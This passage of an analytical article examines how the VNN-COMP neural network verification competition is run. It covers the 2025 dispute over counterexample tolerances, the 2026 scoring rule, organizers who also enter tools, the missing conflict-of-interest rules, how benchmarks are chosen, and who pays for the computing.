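The same eleven people wrote the 2025 report. Seven of them had not co-written the previous year's report, and four of those seven were on teams that were competing. Evaluation got the most people, probably because every tool and benchmark had to go through Brix's platform. The platform's frontend is what teams see, and its backend runs their tools on the rented machines.

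The organizers seem to have divided the work according to these roles. In 2024 Johnson asked participants for their contributions to the report, and in August 2025 Wu (2025), the report chair, did so. The competition also became less dependent on personal accounts. In 2024 the benchmark files and results were in Brix's GitHub account, and a year later they were in a shared account named after the competition, which a successor could take over more easily.

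Liu, who had founded the competition with Johnson and chaired it, had no role on the 2025 committee, and the organizers gave no reason in their announcements. VNN-COMP's current website lists Liu among the eight organizers of a half-day lab at the AAAI conference in Singapore on January 21, 2026. The lab taught newcomers how to enter a tool or propose a benchmark. Johnson introduced the subject, Kaulen explained the rules and the evaluation platform, and Manino demonstrated how to prepare a benchmark. Liu had no individual slot. Liu and four other researchers had also proposed a benchmark on networks that certify the safety of control systems, and the teams voted it into the regular track.

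### Papers for taking part

Supporting a long list of benchmarks takes months of engineering, which academics find hard to turn into publications. In 2025 the organizers began offering participants the chance to publish a short paper in the SAIV proceedings, following SV-COMP's example. Johnson presented this in the March call as a way to encourage participation.

Under the guidelines for VNN-COMP 2026, only entrants can submit papers. The papers are optional and describe a tool or a benchmark in four to six pages. They are due in mid-May, before the tools run, so they cannot report that year's results. Reviewers have ten days, and review is single-blind, meaning that the reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors do not know who reviewed it.

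Four of the seven tools ranked in 2025 had such a paper: NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the program committee that reviewed the papers consisted of members of the tool teams, so competitors judged one another's papers, as small fields often must. Nguyen, who chaired the committee, also co-wrote the NeuralSAT paper. The stakes were lower than in the benchmark vote, because papers don't affect the ranking.

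The papers may also show how much teams tune their tools, a practice that Brix and the other organizers had criticized in 2023. The 2026 guidelines require a section on the tool's setup and suggest that authors state whether they used the default settings or changed them for the competition. Authors who used different settings for different benchmarks should summarize them. These guidelines do not limit how much a team can tune its tool.

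## The 2026 edition: disputed results, competing organizers and funding

In 2026 the organizers changed how they check counterexamples because of a problem they had found while writing the previous year's report. The problem affected the ranking of two tools from the research groups of the two general chairs.

### Two rankings for 2025

Some inputs made a network violate its requirement on one machine but not on another. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different hardware can round differently, so an output very close to the limit may land on either side of it. This is why, as Wu explained to participants, the organizers published two rankings. For one, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification exactly when they ran it themselves. For the other, they also accepted it if it came within 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. Only fifth and sixth place changed:

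| Tool | Exact check | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| NNV (Johnson's group) | 796.4 points, 5th | 697.3 points, 6th |
| nnenum (Bak's group) | 740.3 points, 6th | 740.8 points, 5th |

The tolerance lowered several tools' scores because, under the burden-of-proof rule, each additional counterexample that the organizers accept can also refute another tool's unsat answer. According to the figures that Kaulen and colleagues published for the two rankings, 433 unsat answers went from correct to wrong with the tolerance. SobolBox had given 382 of them, NNV 19 and nnenum none. Each of NNV's 19 answers went from earning 10 points to losing 150. NNV's total fell by 99.1 points, about what a single benchmark is worth, so most of the 19 may have been on the same benchmark.

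Kaulen and colleagues used the exact check to rank the tools in their summary table, which put NNV fifth, and noted that the order would reverse with the tolerance. Publishing both rankings was sensible. The organizers had done much the same with startup times in 2021, and in 2023 they added an appendix showing how the tools would have ranked if missing or incorrect outputs had been penalized. This works less well when the choice affects first place, since a competition normally needs one winner.

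### How two opposite answers can both be correct

A tolerance also creates a logical problem, because the organizers can accept a counterexample to a requirement that holds. Suppose a network takes a single input x between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 0.99995, and the requirement is that its output stay below 1. The output never exceeds 0.99995, so the requirement holds and a tool that answers unsat is right. If a second tool answers sat and submits x = 1 as its counterexample, the organizers accept the counterexample, because a tolerance of 0.0001 allows any output of at least 0.9999.

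Both tools are then correct, but the first proved the original requirement, while the second found a violation of a slightly stricter one. If the organizers applied the burden-of-proof rule, the first tool would lose 150 points for a valid proof.

Ladner and colleagues describe the solution for 2026. The organizers now check that the input lies within the allowed range, with no tolerance. They then run the network on it with fixed versions of the software and check the output. If the output violates the requirement exactly, the sat answer is correct, and any tool that answered unsat gets the penalty. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives full points, but the organizers do not use its answer to penalize other tools.

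In the example, the two tools would score as follows for networks with slightly different outputs:

| Submitted x | Network's output | Tool that answered sat | Tool that answered unsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00002 | +10 | −150 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | +10 | +10 |
| 1 | 0.99950 | −150 | +10 |
| 1.00001 (outside the range) | 1.00002 | −150 | +10 |

In the second row, both tools still score although only one can be right. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, which seems reasonable, since the alternative is to penalize a tool for a rounding error. But a tool could in principle collect points by searching for near misses. The new tolerance is a hundred times larger than the one the organizers tried in 2025. It is also absolute, so it is looser for networks with small output values.

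The result of the check can still depend on hardware, because the organizers run it on the processor of whichever machine type the team chose. Ten of the 2026 tools used one type and three used another, so the same counterexample could pass for one tool and fail for another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases extremely close to the limit may change category.

### The 2026 team

Ben Wooding, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, sent out the *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* on February 21, 2026 (Wooding, 2026). He signed it as publicity chair, a role that the 2025 committee did not have. Early in the year, the VNN-COMP website listed the same eleven organizers in the same roles as in 2025 and did not yet include Wooding.

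Nine people wrote the 2026 report. Wooding and Julien Girard-Satabin of CEA List, a French research institute, were new. Brix, Koller, Flinkow and Duong had co-written the previous report but not this one. They may still have been organizers, because the website listed all four as chairs for 2026, and people can help run an edition without writing its report. The authors thank Volkan Şahin, for example, for significant work on the evaluation system, though Şahin is neither an author nor on the website's list.

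### Organizers' own tools

Six of the 2026 report's nine authors also competed that year, and their teams entered seven of the 13 tools. Organizers have entered tools in every ranked edition. The table lists their places in the main ranking, based on the reports from Bak and colleagues on 2021 through Ladner and colleagues on 2026. For 2026, it includes only the report's authors.

| Edition | Tools ranked | Organizers' tools |
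|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 | nnenum, 8th (Bak); NNV, 9th (Johnson); NV.jl, 10th (Liu) |
| 2022 | 11 | MN-BaB, 2nd (Müller); nnenum, 4th (Bak); Debona, 8th (Brix) |
| 2023 | 7 | α,β-CROWN, 1st (Brix); nnenum, 5th (Bak); NNV, 6th (Johnson) |
| 2024 | 8 | Marabou, 3rd (Wu); nnenum, 4th (Bak); NNV, 5th (Johnson) |
| 2025 | 7 | NeuralSAT, 2nd (Duong, Nguyen); CORA, 4th (Koller, Ladner); NNV, 5th (Johnson); nnenum, 6th (Bak) |
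| 2026 | 13 | Vibecheck, 2nd (Bak); NeuralSAT, 4th (Nguyen); NNV, 5th (Johnson, Wooding); CORA, 6th (Ladner); n2v, 8th (Johnson, Wooding); SuperSimple, 9th (Kaulen); nnenum, 11th (Bak) |

α,β-CROWN has won all six ranked editions, and only in 2023 did its team include an organizer. That was Brix, who was also the first author of that year's report. The tool won by 336.8 points, far more than a few disputed answers could have changed.

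The winning team's other ties to the organizers are looser. In 2021 and 2022 some of its members worked at Carnegie Mellon, Liu's university. In the 2024 report by Brix and colleagues, the team thanks Brix for helping to develop its tool, α,β-CROWN, but says his help did not include direct work on the competition's benchmarks. The summary tables for 2025 and 2026 still list Brix's university, RWTH Aachen, next to the tool, but the team's own entries list every member at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

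Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to create Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. If other teams can work as quickly, more may enter.

Little evidence suggests that organizers have been lenient with their own tools. In 2026 they marked 1,135 answers as incorrect or as missing a counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, a new tool by Shriver, who appears to have helped organize the 2023 edition. Agate scored zero, partly because a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. Tools whose developers co-wrote the competition report accounted for 167 of the other 180. NeuralSAT alone had 94. It finished only 88.1 points behind third-placed PyRAT and might have placed higher without the penalties.

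Organizers can also affect the ranking through the choice of benchmarks. The report's authors or their tool teams proposed at least seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. Five of the eleven teams included a report author. Each team had one vote, so those five were one vote short of the number needed to put a benchmark in the regular track by themselves.

Kaulen's benchmark shows how an organizer who also competes can unintentionally influence the results. Kaulen looked for hard problems by running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 candidates, sorting them by how long it took, and selecting 60, including 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. This is a practical way to measure difficulty, but it selects problems that are hard for one competitor, and some of them may be easier for other tools. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, mainly as a baseline. It uses only simple techniques, and if it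 solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is probably too easy to be useful.

### Safeguards and their limits

The organizers rely mainly on openness and automation. They publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so anyone can recompute the ranking, and most teams publish the exact version of the tool they entered. This would make it hard for an organizer to change a score without anyone noticing. An automated system runs the tools and returns the results to the teams, who can later review the draft report. According to Wooding's schedule, the rules were due to be final on May 1, two months before the tool deadline.

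These measures are less effective when a tool gives a wrong answer that no competitor can refute. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* describes an example. Marabou answered unsat on all 200 problems in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of network for classifying images. α,β-CROWN, the only other tool to score on the benchmark, proved 79 of them. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's answers were unreliable. Marabou relied on a commercial optimization program that could report that no solution existed when one should have existed.

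Marabou had received 100 points for this benchmark and would have placed fourth instead of second without them. The organizers noted that they might update the results, but Marabou is still second in the published ranking. A rival's audit had found the error, as the organizers hoped audits would, but the published rules did not say what should happen next. The α,β-CROWN team had itself proposed the benchmark and had filtered out most of the problems that had counterexamples, so another tool was unlikely to expose a wrong unsat answer during the competition.

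Two of the 2026 benchmarks address this weakness. Manino built one from 100 logic puzzles with known answers. Half of the puzzles have a solution and therefore a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team contributed the other, in which it planted counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. However, Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as an idea to explore, which suggests that the organizers still judge these benchmarks by comparing the tools with one another.

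It is also unclear what counts as a proof. SobolBox's unsat answers are, in its author's words, "high-confidence but unsound". For larger networks, NNV includes a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees. If no other tool finds a counterexample, an unsat answer from either earns the same 10 points as a full proof. Such methods are worth including because they can handle networks that exact ones cannot, but a separate category might be fairer. Johnson, as a general chair and a member of the NNV team, would have an interest in that decision.

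The rules in the six annual reports on the ranked editions include no recusal or conflict-of-interest rule, so they would not have prevented Bak and Johnson from helping to decide how to rank nnenum and NNV in 2025. The organizers may have an informal practice for handling conflicts of interest, or may have discussed one in the GitHub threads.

SV-COMP, the software verification contest that Liu and Johnson cited as a model in 2020, has a jury made up of the chair and one member of each participating team. ARCH-COMP's jury is similar. Such a jury gives teams without an organizer an equal say, although conflicts of interest remain because nearly everyone on it competes. In VNN-COMP 2026, teams without an organizer would have held six of the eleven team seats. They currently vote on the benchmarks but can only comment on the rules and on disputed results. A VNN-COMP jury could have chosen between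 the two rankings for 2025.

### Who pays for the computing

MathWorks and SafeIntelligence, a company that works on verifying machine learning models, paid for the computing in 2026. MathWorks had also contributed in 2025, together with CEA List. Both MathWorks and CEA List have an interest in particular tools, since CEA List develops PyRAT and MathWorks sells MATLAB, the programming environment that NNV and CORA need. There is no evidence that either sponsor influenced the results. PyRAT came third both in 2025, when CEA List was a sponsor, and in 2026, when it was not.

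The competition is looking for more sponsors. On its website, VNN-COMP offers to display their logos and let them fund cash prizes, but lists no conditions to limit their influence on decisions.

The final evaluation is probably not very expensive. The time limits for all the problems in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so 13 tools could use at most about 1,920 hours of machine time. That would cost less than $6,000 at around $3 an hour, the price Müller and colleagues gave for most of the machines in 2022. The actual cost should be lower, because tools solve many problems well before the limit and skip some benchmarks. Machine setup and teams' test runs cost extra, and the number of test runs is much harder to predict.

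Ladner and colleagues say that one reason for publishing the evaluation platform's code is that running all the submissions on Amazon's cloud is expensive. Teams that do practice runs on their own servers take on some of that cost, and the organizers asked anyone without access to a server to let them know.

Publishing the code also makes the competition less dependent on the platform's operator, because another group could take over. Competitors can inspect how the system runs their tools. In 2022 the platform ran on Brix's own website. The 2025 competition used a submission system at a Technical University of Munich address, and researchers from that university enter CORA, a competing tool.

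The organizers also hope the published platform will make it easier to stop using Amazon's cloud. That could save money, but no competitor owns Amazon's machines. If the final evaluation moved to a university that enters a tool, that university would control the hardware that runs its competitors' tools.
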